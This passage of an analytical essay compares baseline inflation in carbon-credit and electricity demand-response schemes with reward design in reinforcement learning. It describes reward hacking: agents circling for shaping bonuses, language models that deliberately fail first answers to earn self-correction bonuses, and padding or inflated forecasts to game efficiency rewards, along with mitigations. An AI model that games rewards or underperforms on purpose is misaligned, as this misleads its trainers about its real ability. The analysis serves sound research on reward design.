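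- the emissions of the best available technology that is economically feasible and environmentally sound;
- a benchmark, set at the average of the best performers, who can make up at most the top 20 percent of comparable output;
- the project's existing or historical emissions, for cases with little data on similar activities.

This kind of benchmark improves on a plain average because a plant that is not among the best performers cannot raise it by emitting more.

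Historical baselines get a deduction in the first year. The developer calculates the deduction in two ways and uses whichever gives the lower baseline. Suppose historical emissions are 100 tonnes with an uncertainty of 5 percent, and the project is expected to cut them to 40. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 95. Subtracting a tenth of the expected 60-tonne reduction gives 94, so the baseline is 94 and the project earns 54 credits instead of 60. With an uncertainty of 20 percent, the baseline would be 80 and the project would earn 40.

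The UN's announcement, reprinted in Scoop's *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market*, gives the example of a baseline 10 percent below business as usual. For most projects, the minimum in the formula is smaller than that, because it is 10 percent of the reduction rather than of the baseline.

From the second year, the deduction grows each year by at least 1 percent of the first year's baseline emissions. This applies to all three starting points, although technology baselines and benchmarks have no deduction in the first year. The project in the example would earn about 45 credits in its tenth year. A project that cuts emissions only from 100 to 90 tonnes would earn 9 credits in its first year and none in its tenth, even if it still cut the full 10 tonnes. The Supervisory Body can grant exemptions where the deduction would eliminate the credits, but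 not for historical baselines.

The deductions do little to discourage inflation. When the 10 percent minimum applies, an extra tonne in the historical record still earns 0.9 credits in the first year. Other parts of the standard do more to discourage it. The developer must estimate business as usual separately, using the most cautious of the plausible scenarios, and the lower of the two baselines applies each year. This safeguard is weaker than it seems, because the separate estimate can also start from historical emissions, in which case an inflated record raises both baselines. A historical baseline expires when the old equipment would have worn out, which removes the reward the CDM gave owners for keeping old HCFC-22 lines running. Anyone who proposes a calculation method must also identify and prevent any incentive to inflate reductions, including by raising output.

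Ten days before the standard was adopted, Carbon Market Watch (2025) complained that the draft left out parts of the rules governments had agreed for the mechanism. Gold Standard, which certifies carbon credits, later argued that the first method drafted under the standard, which covers landfill methane, was too strict. The draft method phased out credits for flaring (burning the gas without using it). Gold Standard wanted to keep credits for flaring as a backup, up to a limit of 15 percent, and to base exemptions on economic analysis.

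The Supervisory Body approved the landfill method in October 2025. The baseline falls faster for sites that only flare the gas than for sites that generate energy with it, according to UNFCCC's *UN Body agrees first methodology under Paris Agreement carbon market* (2025). The Supervisory Body said it aimed to reward the better solution. This difference is a debatable defence against over-crediting, because a site that sells energy has another source of income and may be more likely to go ahead without credits.

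UNFCCC's *N2O abatement from nitric acid production* followed in May 2026 and is the method most similar to the HFC-23 rules. Making nitric acid releases nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that plants can destroy with a catalyst. The method gives every plant that introduces or restarts destruction a baseline of 3.99 kg of nitrous oxide per tonne of acid, unless the host country sets a lower one. A plant that forms less gas therefore keeps its credits, whereas an HFC-23 operator lost credits by improving the waste ratio. The common baseline will still be wrong for individual plants. A plant that would have released 3 kg per tonne is credited with 0.99 kg too much, and one that would have released 7 kg is credited with 3.01 kg too little.

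The method also sets early cut-off dates. Only production lines that were running by the end of 2025 can join. To get the higher baseline, an operator that used to destroy the gas must show that it stopped before 2021 or early that year. Otherwise it gets a baseline of 0.60 kg, and only for certain upgrades. This keeps operators from profiting by switching off a catalyst now and selling credits for switching it on again. Former CDM projects, however, get the higher baseline regardless of when their equipment was running.

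The limit on production equals the line's rated hourly capacity multiplied by the hours it ran that year, so an operator can raise the limit by running the line for longer. This probably matters little, because producing a tonne of acid earns only about one credit, while producing a tonne of HCFC-22 at a 3 percent waste ratio earned 351.

As under the CDM, governments have a reason not to require plants to destroy the gas. Once a law requires it, the plants stop earning credits, unless the law itself relies on the mechanism.

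The mechanism's first credits, approved in February 2026, went to a project that distributes efficient cookstoves in Myanmar. They do not test the new standard, because the project transferred from the CDM and the Supervisory Body did not approve its first cookstove methods under the new rules until October (Arias, Kumbar and Yang, *New Rules, Old Questions*, 2026). According to UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026), the project received about 40 percent fewer credits than the CDM would have issued. That cut removes all the over-crediting only if the CDM's figure was at most 1.67 times the real reduction.

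Critics doubt that it was enough. According to Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026), more than 130 groups wanted the credits suspended and the project investigated. The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026) reports concerns about systematic over-crediting, weak checks in a conflict zone and remote audits. The UN will review these concerns in February 2027. Arias and colleagues, who write for a campaign group, point out that a household can accept a new stove and keep using the old one, and that the wood it saves may not have come from a living forest. A percentage deduction corrects these errors in measuring and interpreting wood use only if someone knows roughly how large they are.

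### Customers who report their own baselines

An electricity operator can also ask customers for their baselines and make exaggeration unprofitable. In the simpler form of a mechanism that Muthirayan and colleagues designed in 2017, each customer reports a baseline *f* before an event, and the operator then calls on each customer with probability *α*. Customers who are called earn a reward for every kilowatt-hour their use falls below *f*. The others pay a penalty on the same basis, so they have to use what they reported or pay for the difference.

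In their example, electricity costs $0.15 per kWh and no customer values it at more than $1.30. The reward is $1.15 per kWh, which adds up to $1.30 with the $0.15 the customer saves on its bill. One household would use 5 kWh and values each at $0.80. It gains $0.65 per kWh by using electricity and $1.15 by giving it up, so it uses nothing when called. The table gives its total gain for three reports, with a penalty of $0.15.

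| Reported baseline | Gain if called | Gain if not called | Average if called 10% of the time | Average if called 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kWh | $4.60 | $3.25 | $3.39 | $3.52 |
| 5 kWh (true) | $5.75 | $3.25 | $3.50 | $3.75 |
| 6 kWh | $6.90 | $3.10 | $3.48 | $3.86 |

Reporting too little is always a mistake, because the household loses part of its reward when called and gains nothing when not called. Reporting an extra kilowatt-hour earns $1.15 when called. When not called, the household either pays the penalty or runs an appliance it does not need, at a cost of $0.15. With reward *R* and retail price *r*, exaggeration loses money on average when

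*α* × *R* < (1 − *α*) × *r*, or *α* < *r* / (*R* + *r*).

Here the limit is 0.15/1.30, or 11.5 percent. Below it, truthful reporting is the household's best choice whatever other customers do, because their reports do not affect its reward or penalty. A higher penalty would not raise the limit, since the household can always avoid the penalty by buying electricity at the retail price and wasting it. The cheapest version of the mechanism sets the probability at exactly 11.5 percent, where exaggeration breaks even, so a cautious operator would stay a little below that.

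Calling each customer so rarely is expensive. To get 100 kWh from households that give up 5 kWh each, the operator needs 20 households at a time and must recruit about 173. With ten events and a recruitment cost of $2 per household, the total cost is $1.51 per kWh of reduction, compared with a theoretical minimum of $0.71 for mechanisms of this kind. Most of the excess comes from paying everyone $1.15, including people who would accept much less.

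The full mechanism lowers the cost to $0.84 by also asking customers how much they value electricity. The operator sorts customers into groups, picks a group at random, and calls the members with the lowest reported values until it reaches its target. Each called customer's reward depends on the highest value reported by the customers the operator would have called if that customer were absent. A customer's own report affects whether it is called but not how much it earns, much as the winner of a second-price auction pays the runner-up's bid.

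The proof needs strong assumptions. Customers must act rationally, not coordinate, and know exactly how much they will use and what it is worth to them. Each kilowatt-hour must be worth the same up to the baseline and nothing beyond it, and the operator must know the highest value any customer could have. The full version also requires that customers not know how the operator forms the groups.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption about extra electricity. If the household values extra cooling at $0.10 per kWh, wasting a kilowatt-hour costs it only $0.05. The highest safe probability then falls from 11.5 percent to about 4 percent, and the operator needs nearly three times as many recruits. The mechanism is also a poor fit for carbon credits. Where venting a gas costs almost nothing, the safe probability is close to zero, and a penalty for emitting less than reported would encourage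 pollution.

Muthirayan and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in 2019. In their version, customers' use varies at random, customers report only a baseline, and those not called pay a penalty for deviating from it in either direction. Small deviations have to be exempt, or honest customers could lose money by taking part. This version limits baseline inflation but does not eliminate it. Customers may also tire of forecasting or do it badly, but the researchers expect home energy management systems to do it for them eventually.

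### Buying the baseline first

Under another kind of contract, a customer must buy its baseline in advance and can then sell back whatever it does not use. At a purchase price of *r* per unit, the customer first pays *r* × *B* and then receives *p* × (*B* − *m*), so each extra unit of baseline costs it *r*.

Suppose a season has 250 hours in which events are possible. Electricity is worth $1.40 per kWh in the 10 hours with events and $0.10 in the other 240, an average of 15.2 cents. A household that buys an extra 1 kWh for every hour at this average price pays $38. If it uses none of this extra electricity, it sells it back for $14 in the event hours and $24 in the rest, and breaks even. A family on holiday still receives money during an event, but it is selling electricity it has already bought, so the operator isn't paying for a false saving.

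This would probably have stopped the Rumford paper mill, which spent $120,000 on extra grid electricity during its five base days. Buying that electricity at the same price on all of the roughly 130 working days would have cost about $3.1 million, more than the $2.84 million the mill received.

However, if the baseline is priced below what the electricity will be worth on average, customers will buy as much as the contract allows. They will do the same if they can pay the average price but buy only for the hours when they expect events. The operator therefore needs good forecasts or a limit on purchases. Customers also take on a risk that ordinary demand response does not involve, because a household that uses more electricity during an event than it bought pays $1.40 for each extra kilowatt-hour. Many would presumably prefer a programme in which they can only gain.

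### Removing the baseline

If the purchase price equals the sale price, the customer's account is −*pB* + *p* × (*B* − *m*) = −*pm*. The baseline cancels out, so the customer pays *p* for every unit used, as with a carbon tax.

Participants can still cheat by under-reporting *m*. The unexplained gap between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions suggests this can happen on a large scale. A government can make a charge easier to accept by returning the money, as long as the refund doesn't depend on past emissions. An equal payment to every household meets this condition, although heavy users will still be worse off.

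Where no authority can impose a charge, a fund can pay for equipment directly. The payment then depends on the equipment's cost, so a higher baseline brings no extra money. The fund that the Öko-Institut proposed for HFC-23 in 2004 would have cost far less than the credits.

An owner who gets equipment for free can still exaggerate the supplier's bill, or may have been planning to buy the equipment anyway. Switching it off saves the owner money, so the fund has to cover running costs and check that the equipment is working. The fund also has to know in advance what to pay for. That was easy with HFC-23, because almost every plant needed an incinerator, but it is much harder when savings depend on many small decisions, such as how a factory schedules its machines. Payments against a baseline instead let the participant find the cheapest method.

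## Reinforcement learning rewards for improvement

Researchers who train AI systems sometimes reward improvement too. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to raise the total reward. Later rewards often count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. If getting worse before improving leads to a higher total, training can arrive at that behaviour by trial and error, without the agent understanding the reward or intending to exploit it.

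Designers use improvement rewards because the reward they care about may be rare. An agent that earns points only on reaching a distant goal can wander for a long time without learning anything. Adding smaller rewards along the way is called reward shaping. It can backfire if the agent gains more when its score rises than it loses when the score falls, or if training does not count the loss against the action that caused it.

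### A bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, their first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

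On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other half. If it earned a point for each metre of approach and lost none for moving away, it would gain 40 points per lap and end up where it began. Some electricity programmes have the same flaw, because they pay customers for apparent reductions without charging them for apparent increases.

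### Charging for lost ground

Klassen gives a simplified version with four positions in a row before the goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for the final move to the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. The table shows an agent taking two steps forward and two steps back, with and without a matching penalty for moving back.

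| Move | Cost of moving | One-sided bonus | Two-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 to 2 | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| Position 2 to 3 | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| Position 3 to 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Position 2 to 1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | −4 | +6 | 0 |

With the one-sided bonus, the round trip earns 2 points after the penalty for moving. Going straight to the goal earns 106 points, but the agent can always add 2 more by making another round trip first, so an agent that maximizes points never finishes. With the two-sided bonus, every round trip loses 4 points.

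The one-sided bonus does less harm if the agent discounts later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth about 103 points, while endless round trips are worth only about 50. At 0.999, the round trips are worth about 500. A longer horizon makes this loophole more profitable, just as a longer crediting period made inflating a baseline more profitable.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe in general. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a move from *s* to *s*′, the agent receives

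bonus = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Call the potentials of the states the agent passes through Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on. After discounting, the bonuses add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + …

The first bonus adds γΦ₁ and the second subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way, so after *T* steps only γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ<sub>*T*</sub> − Φ₀ is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, and the whole series of bonuses adds up to −Φ₀ whatever the agent does. The bonuses therefore change the value of every policy by the same amount and don't affect which policy is best.

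If the designer leaves γ out of the formula, the round trip earns a net bonus. The bonus for each move is then the plain difference in potential, which is 3 points per position. When γ is 0.9, the discounted bonuses total 3 + 2.7 − 2.43 − 2.19 = 1.08 points, because the gains come before the losses and are discounted less. With the correct formula, the four bonuses are 2.7, 2.4, −3.3 and −3, and their discounted total is zero.

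Ng and colleagues' theorem is that every optimal policy with such bonuses is also optimal without them, and vice versa. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies are preserved too. Without discounting (γ = 1), two further conditions apply:

- Every policy must eventually lead to a final state where no more rewards are available. An agent that could circle forever would violate this condition.
- The final state must have a potential of zero, so the agent gives back on its last move whatever it has gained in potential.

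Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of bonus for moving between states can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore needs to know more about the environment. A one-sided bonus may still be harmless in a particular case, as in the example with γ = 0.99.

The theorem concerns the best policy, which training may not find. Shaping is meant to make finding it easier. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses learns in the same way as one without them whose initial estimates of future reward already include the potentials. The bonuses can therefore speed up or slow down training, depending on how good the potentials are, but they don't change which policy is best or correct any flaws in the original reward.

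Rewarding an agent at every step for the level of a score, instead of for changes in it, creates a different problem. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts the two approaches. In Klassen's example, an agent that earned 9 points for every step it spent next to the goal would do better to stay there than to collect 100 points once, unless it heavily discounted future rewards.

The cancellation depends on Φ₀ being outside the agent's control. If the agent could act before the bonuses began to count, it could lower its starting potential without penalty and then earn points by restoring it. The paper mills in Maine did something similar when they turned down their generators during the five days that set their baselines. An agent rewarded for using fewer tokens (pieces of text) than in an earlier run could also gain by using more tokens than it needed in that earlier run.

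### Rewarding a language model for correcting itself

When a language model answers a problem twice, its first answer sets the baseline for its second. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used this set-up at Google DeepMind in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, with two Gemini models that are now long out of date. After the first answer, whether it was right or wrong, they told the model that there might be an error and that it should correct it if so.

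When the researchers simply rewarded correct answers, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not. The model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. This is a good strategy on the training problems, but it does not teach the model to find mistakes. Their method, SCoRe, therefore adds a bonus to the second attempt:

bonus = α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They set α to 10.

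| First answer | Second answer | Points for correct answers | Bonus | Total | Total at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +α | 1 + α | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −α | 1 − α | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that can solve a problem earns more by failing first whenever 1 + α is greater than 2, or α is above 1. Unlike the bicycle's reward, this bonus is symmetrical, since spoiling a correct answer loses as many points as repairing a wrong one earns. The loophole exists because the first answer sets the baseline for measuring improvement but earns only 1 point for being right.

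Potential-based shaping would close this loophole by also adding α for a correct first answer and subtracting all the gains in potential at the end. Right-then-right would then earn 2 points and wrong-then-right 1. But the bonus was added to favour self-correction over leaving a good first answer unchanged, and it would no longer do so.

### Why SCoRe did not pay for failing first

The totals in the table matter only if training credits the first answer with later rewards. Kumar and colleagues explain in an appendix that SCoRe credited each answer only with its own immediate reward, equivalent to a discount factor of zero. A correct first answer therefore earned 1 point and a wrong one earned nothing, even if a large bonus followed.

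Suppose instead that training credited the first answer with later rewards, discounted by γ, and that the second answer was always right. A correct first answer would be worth 1 + γ, and a wrong one γ × (1 + α). Failing first would pay if

γ × α > 1.

With α at 10, any discount factor γ above 0.1 would be enough. Kumar and colleagues tried a γ of 0.8, but with α at 1, so the product αγ was below the threshold of 1. The model went back to leaving its first answer unchanged.

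Crediting the answers separately also changes the effect of the bonus. The second answer earns (1 + α) × *r*₂ − α × *r*₁, but *r*₁ is already fixed by then, so subtracting it does not affect which second answer is best. On average, the bonus should therefore push training in the same direction as a reward of 11 points for a correct second answer, with no comparison to the first. The first answer works like a baseline from before a scheme began, which the participant can no longer change.

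SCoRe also constrained the first answers with a penalty that grew as they became less like the original model's. This offered limited protection because the strict version of the penalty applied only in the first of two training stages, before the researchers introduced the bonus. The strict penalty was meant to get the model used to giving two different answers, and its coefficient was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming. In the second stage, both answers had only the ordinary penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01.

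The accuracy figures show no sign that the model learned to fail first. The researchers tested it on 500 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Test and training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| MATH, trained on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| MATH, SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
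| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% |

The most useful comparison is between SCoRe with and without the bonus. First-attempt accuracy on MATH was 60.0 percent in both cases, so the bonus apparently did not lower it. Training on single attempts produced only nine more correct first answers. The fall on HumanEval was two problems, too few to suggest deliberate failure.

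Even if training had credited the bonus to the first answer, an honest mistake usually would not have earned it, because the trained model corrected only 14.5 percent of its wrong first answers on MATH. At α = 10 and without discounting, a wrong first answer would have been worth about 1.6 points on average, slightly less than the 1.7 points for a correct one. A deliberate mistake on a problem the model could already solve would be much easier to correct and could earn close to 11 points. To find this strategy, training would have to produce deliberate mistakes and reliable corrections on the same problems.

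### Small models that got worse first

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, did observe training that lowered the first score. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write short programs in two attempts. Their reward was

(*r*₂ − *r*₁) + *c* × *r*₁,

where *c* sets how much a good first answer counts. Training credited the whole reward to both answers, so the first answer could earn points for a later improvement. During training, *r*₁ and *r*₂ were the shares of tests that each program passed, but the incentive is easier to see if an answer is either right or wrong:

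| First answer | Second answer | Reward at *c* = 0 | Reward at *c* = 0.5 | Reward at *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *c* was 0, the model was rewarded only for improvement, and training often increased the reward by making the first answer worse. This is baseline inflation in a language model, although the researchers produced it deliberately to test their formula. When *c* was 1, only the second answer counted, and the models did not learn to correct themselves.

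The researchers settled on 0.5. At that setting, a wrong answer followed by a right one still earns twice as much as two right answers, but first-attempt accuracy mostly improved. Across three models and three sets of programming problems, it rose in eight of nine cases and fell by about 1 percentage point in the other. The size of the gains is misleading, however, because a preparatory stage had left the starting models much worse at one of the problem sets, MBPP. The Qwen model rose from 9 to 45 percent on MBPP, but the original version had scored 43.8 percent with three worked examples in its prompt.

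An explanation is that small models are bad at repairing their mistakes. Let *k* be the chance that a correct first answer stays correct, and *q* the chance that the model repairs a wrong one. A correct first answer is then worth *k* − (1 − *c*) on average, and a wrong one is worth *q*. Getting it right first pays if

*k* − *q* > 1 − *c*.

After training, the Qwen model kept about 96 percent of its correct answers on MBPP and repaired about 20 percent of its wrong ones. The difference of 0.76 is above the threshold of 0.5, so a correct first answer was the better choice. At *c* = 0 the threshold is 1, which the difference cannot exceed, so a correct first answer is never the better choice.

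This protection weakens as models improve. If the same model could repair more than 46 percent of its wrong answers, failing first would earn more reward even at *c* = 0.5. The repair rate would pass that level sooner for deliberate mistakes than for honest ones. The good results for first answers at this model size are therefore weak evidence that the formula would be safe for a much more capable model.

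Cho and colleagues also tried SCoRe's strict constraint on first answers, which they describe as a safeguard against lowering the first score. With small models, training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. The Qwen model hardly ever revised its work. When its second answer was wrong, it had made almost no changes in 93 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for a Gemini model. The constraint on the first answer therefore also kept the second from changing. Training no longer collapsed when the researchers removed the constraint or first taught the model to give two different answers. Training of a small Llama model eventually collapsed even without the constraint, which they attribute to the model rarely earning any reward.

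### Teaching correction without an improvement bonus

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) taught models to check and correct their own mathematics without rewarding improvement. In one version, the model earned 1 point if its last answer was right and lost 1 if it was wrong. Succeeding on the second attempt earned the same as succeeding on the first, so the model gained nothing by failing first. In the other version, each answer and each check had its own reward.

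This second version compared rewards against a reference point that was hard to manipulate. Training compared the reward for each step with the average for other steps that had the same record of earlier successes and failures, so a correct answer after one failure was compared with other answers after one failure. The model could not make a success look larger by failing first, as it could when the bonus depended on the change between its own two answers.

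Before the reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues trained the models to imitate examples with several wrong answers followed by a correct one. Such examples could teach the models to make mistakes. To prevent this, the researchers left the wrong answers out of the training signal, so the models learned to produce only the checks and the final correct answer.

One of their models scored 51.0 percent on the same 500 MATH problems at the start, 81.6 percent after imitation, and 84.4 percent after reinforcement learning with a reward for the last answer. It also became much better at correcting wrong answers during the reinforcement learning, so an improvement bonus is not always necessary. Most of the gain in accuracy, however, came from imitating examples.

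*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, treats reward shaping and reward hacking as closely linked, because every extra component gives a policy something else to exploit. It also describes a remedy for models that are rewarded for individual reasoning steps, which is to value each step by the lowest of the rewards that follow it instead of their sum. Applied to two answers, this rule would give 0 for a wrong answer followed by a right one and 1 for two right answers, so a model would gain nothing by failing first. But a model that corrected an honest mistake would also get 0, so the rule would do little to encourage self-correction.

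### Rewarding progress in compression

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an improvement reward for an agent with no particular task. The agent tries to compress everything it has observed, and its reward is the number of bits it saves by finding a better way to do so:

reward = bits needed by the old compressor − bits needed by the new compressor.

Both compressors work on the same data. Schmidhuber intended this as a theory of curiosity that also covers science and art. The agent gets its reward from patterns it has not yet learned but can learn. It gets none from a blank wall, which it can already compress, or from random noise, which it will never be able to compress.

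The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the agent could manufacture such patterns. It could build a device that picks a secret key, encrypts a long run of zeros and displays the result. The agent can't compress this data at first, because it looks like noise to anyone without the key. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can compress the data to almost nothing. If the run is a million bits long and the key has 256 bits, the agent saves nearly a million bits. It can then have the device pick a new key and start again.

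This loophole has the same form as the one in the bicycle example. Let *L* be the number of bits the agent needs to describe everything it has seen. The encrypted data raise *L* by a million bits, with no penalty to the agent. The key then lowers *L* by nearly as much, and the agent is rewarded for the reduction. Comparing both compressors on the same data prevents the agent from earning rewards by discarding difficult observations, but it does not penalize the agent for creating them.

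Charging for every rise in *L* would stop this, but it would also remove the agent's incentive to observe anything new. The total reward would be *L* at the start minus *L* at the end, so the agent would do best by staring at the blank wall. Potential-based shaping has a similar drawback here. It preserves the best policy for some other reward, but this agent has no other reward, so the bonuses would make every policy equally good.

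The objection assumes that the agent can plan ahead and that its compressor can learn to use a key. A system that learns by small adjustments might not learn to use one, because a nearly correct key usually decrypts nothing and so provides no partial progress. The agent could instead build easier puzzles, such as long sequences generated by simple rules it has not seen before. A designer could refuse to reward patterns from devices the agent has built, but would then have to distinguish those devices from legitimate experiments, in which scientists also build equipment to produce data that nobody can yet explain.

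## Evidence on AI agents rewarded for efficiency

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models cheaper to run. A model that reasons before it answers may use hundreds of tokens to add 2 and 3. An agent with tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, may call them more often than the task requires. An efficiency reward is higher when the agent uses fewer tokens or calls. If the reward depends on a baseline that the agent can raise, the agent has an incentive to raise it, like the paper mills.

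### Six possible baselines

The last column of the table assumes ordinary training, which credits each answer only with the reward that the answer itself received.

| What the designer compares the cost with | Can the agent raise the baseline? | Would training credit it for doing so? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because each token or call has a fixed charge | There is no baseline | No |
| The answers of a frozen reference model | No, once the model is frozen | No |
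| Other answers the agent gives to the same task | Yes | No, because the other answers get the credit |
| The agent's own earlier runs | Yes, in the first runs | No, unless early runs share in later rewards |
| The agent's own forecast | Yes | Yes, if beating the forecast pays |
| A reference program the agent can edit | Yes | Yes, if the edited version determines the score |

A fixed penalty per token works like a carbon tax, because it doesn't depend on what the model did before. In the version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 − γ × length. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.8 and one of 1,000 earns 0.9. The weakness is that hard problems need more tokens than easy ones, so correct answers to them earn less. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) instead gives each task its own allowance, equal to the number of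 tool calls in a known correct solution plus some slack. The agent can't change this allowance, but somebody has to supply a solution for every task.

In *O1-Pruner* (2025), the length part of the reward is a frozen reference model's average answer length divided by the length of the new answer, minus 1. If the reference model averages 1,000 tokens, an answer of 500 tokens earns 1 point and one of 2,000 loses half a point. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) adapted this formula to a different training method and replaced the reference model's fixed average with the average length of the trained model's own current answers, so the model can change its baseline.

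Efficiency rewards commonly compare answers within a group. *CARE-PO* (2026) criticises OTC-PO, which compares an agent's tool calls with the fewest in any correct answer in the group, because this minimum "drifts with the policy". If every answer uses ten calls where three would do, ten becomes the standard. The agent then scores well for wasteful work, although it gained nothing by becoming wasteful. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) penalises only length beyond a budget, which it sets at a low quantile of the lengths of the model's acceptable answers. One or two very long answers hardly change this budget.

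### Why padding one answer does not pay

Suppose a model gives four correct answers to the same problem, and each receives a reward of (average length − own length) ÷ 100. If all four are 100 tokens long, each receives 0. If one is 180 tokens long instead, the average rises to 120.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus the average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| The padded answer, 180 tokens | −0.6 | −0.8 |
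| Each of the others, 100 tokens | +0.2 | +0.27 |

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives the calculation in the last column as part of a standard training method. Training makes an answer more likely when this figure is positive and less likely when it is negative. The padding raises the baseline, so the three short answers earn more. But training still makes the padded answer rarer, because the extra reward counts toward the answers that received it, and the 0.2 points that each of them gained count against the padded answer.

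This would change if training gave every answer the group's total reward and padding raised that total. Padding doesn't raise it in the example, because the four rewards always add up to zero. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) also centres its length penalty on zero, so that a model can raise the group's total only by getting more answers right.

With other formulas, padding does raise the total. The formula in *Self-Aligned Reward* is (average length − own length) ÷ own length, limited to between −1 and 1. If one answer has 500 tokens and three have 100 each, the average is 200. The long answer scores −0.6 and the others score 1 each, for a total of 2.4. Four answers of 100 tokens would total 0. A model rewarded on the total could therefore learn to produce an occasional very long answer.

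Training could also reinforce padding if an agent gave both answers in the same run and training credited the first answer with the second's reward. Training worked this way in the self-correction experiments by Cho and colleagues, and first answers got worse when training rewarded only improvement.

### Earlier runs and forecasts

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, used the model's own history. For each training problem they recorded *h*, the length of the shortest correct answer so far. A later correct answer of length *L* earns a bonus of

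cos(90° × *L*/*h*),

which is positive when the answer is shorter than *h* and negative when it is longer, down to a limit of −0.7. Because *h* is a minimum, longer answers later on cannot raise it. *LightSearcher* (2025) applies the same idea to tools by recording the fewest calls in a successful run.

The weak point is the first correct answer, which sets *h* but receives no length bonus or penalty. In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, a first answer of 500 tokens is followed by one of 167 tokens, which receives a bonus of 0.87. A model that wrote 167 tokens both times would get no bonus. Shortening answers gradually, from 500 tokens to 400, 300, 200 and then 167, brings a larger total bonus of 1.45.

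Two features of the training hinder this strategy. First, the model gives several answers each time it attempts a problem, and one short correct answer is enough to set a low *h*, so it would have to pad all of them. Second, training has already finished with the first answers by the time the later bonuses arrive, so it never reinforces the padding that made those bonuses possible.

A forecast is easier to exploit because the model writes it in the same answer as the work. If the reward were the forecast length minus the actual length, a model could forecast 2,000 tokens, use 500 and be rewarded for saving 1,500. Training would then reinforce the high forecast.

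*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rewarding accurate forecasts of answer length. A correct answer gets the highest reward when it is slightly shorter than the forecast, and the minimum when its length differs from the forecast by more than a set percentage. A model that forecast 2,000 tokens and used 500 would therefore get the minimum. Electricity customers who report their own baselines face a similar rule when they must pay for deviating from them.

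The model could still inflate its forecast and then write an answer to match. A separate penalty discourages this when the forecast is longer than the starting model's answer to the same problem, but if the starting model got the problem wrong, the forecast has no limit. A correct answer of nearly 5,000 tokens with a forecast of 5,000 then gets the same reward as one of nearly 1,000 tokens with a forecast of 1,000, so the higher forecast hides waste but doesn't increase the reward.

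### Real savings and lost accuracy

Researchers usually report savings relative to the model before training. This baseline is questionable because ordinary training can also shorten answers. Huang and colleagues showed how much by training each of three small models twice, once with a reward for correct answers only and once with the length reward as well. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer on three mathematics tests, with accuracy in brackets.

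| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | Length reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 7,710 (64.1%) | 5,674 (66.0%) | 3,937 (62.2%) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 4,764 (70.8%) | 4,355 (71.6%) | 3,205 (66.3%) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1,681 (42.5%) | 844 (43.5%) | 694 (41.0%) |

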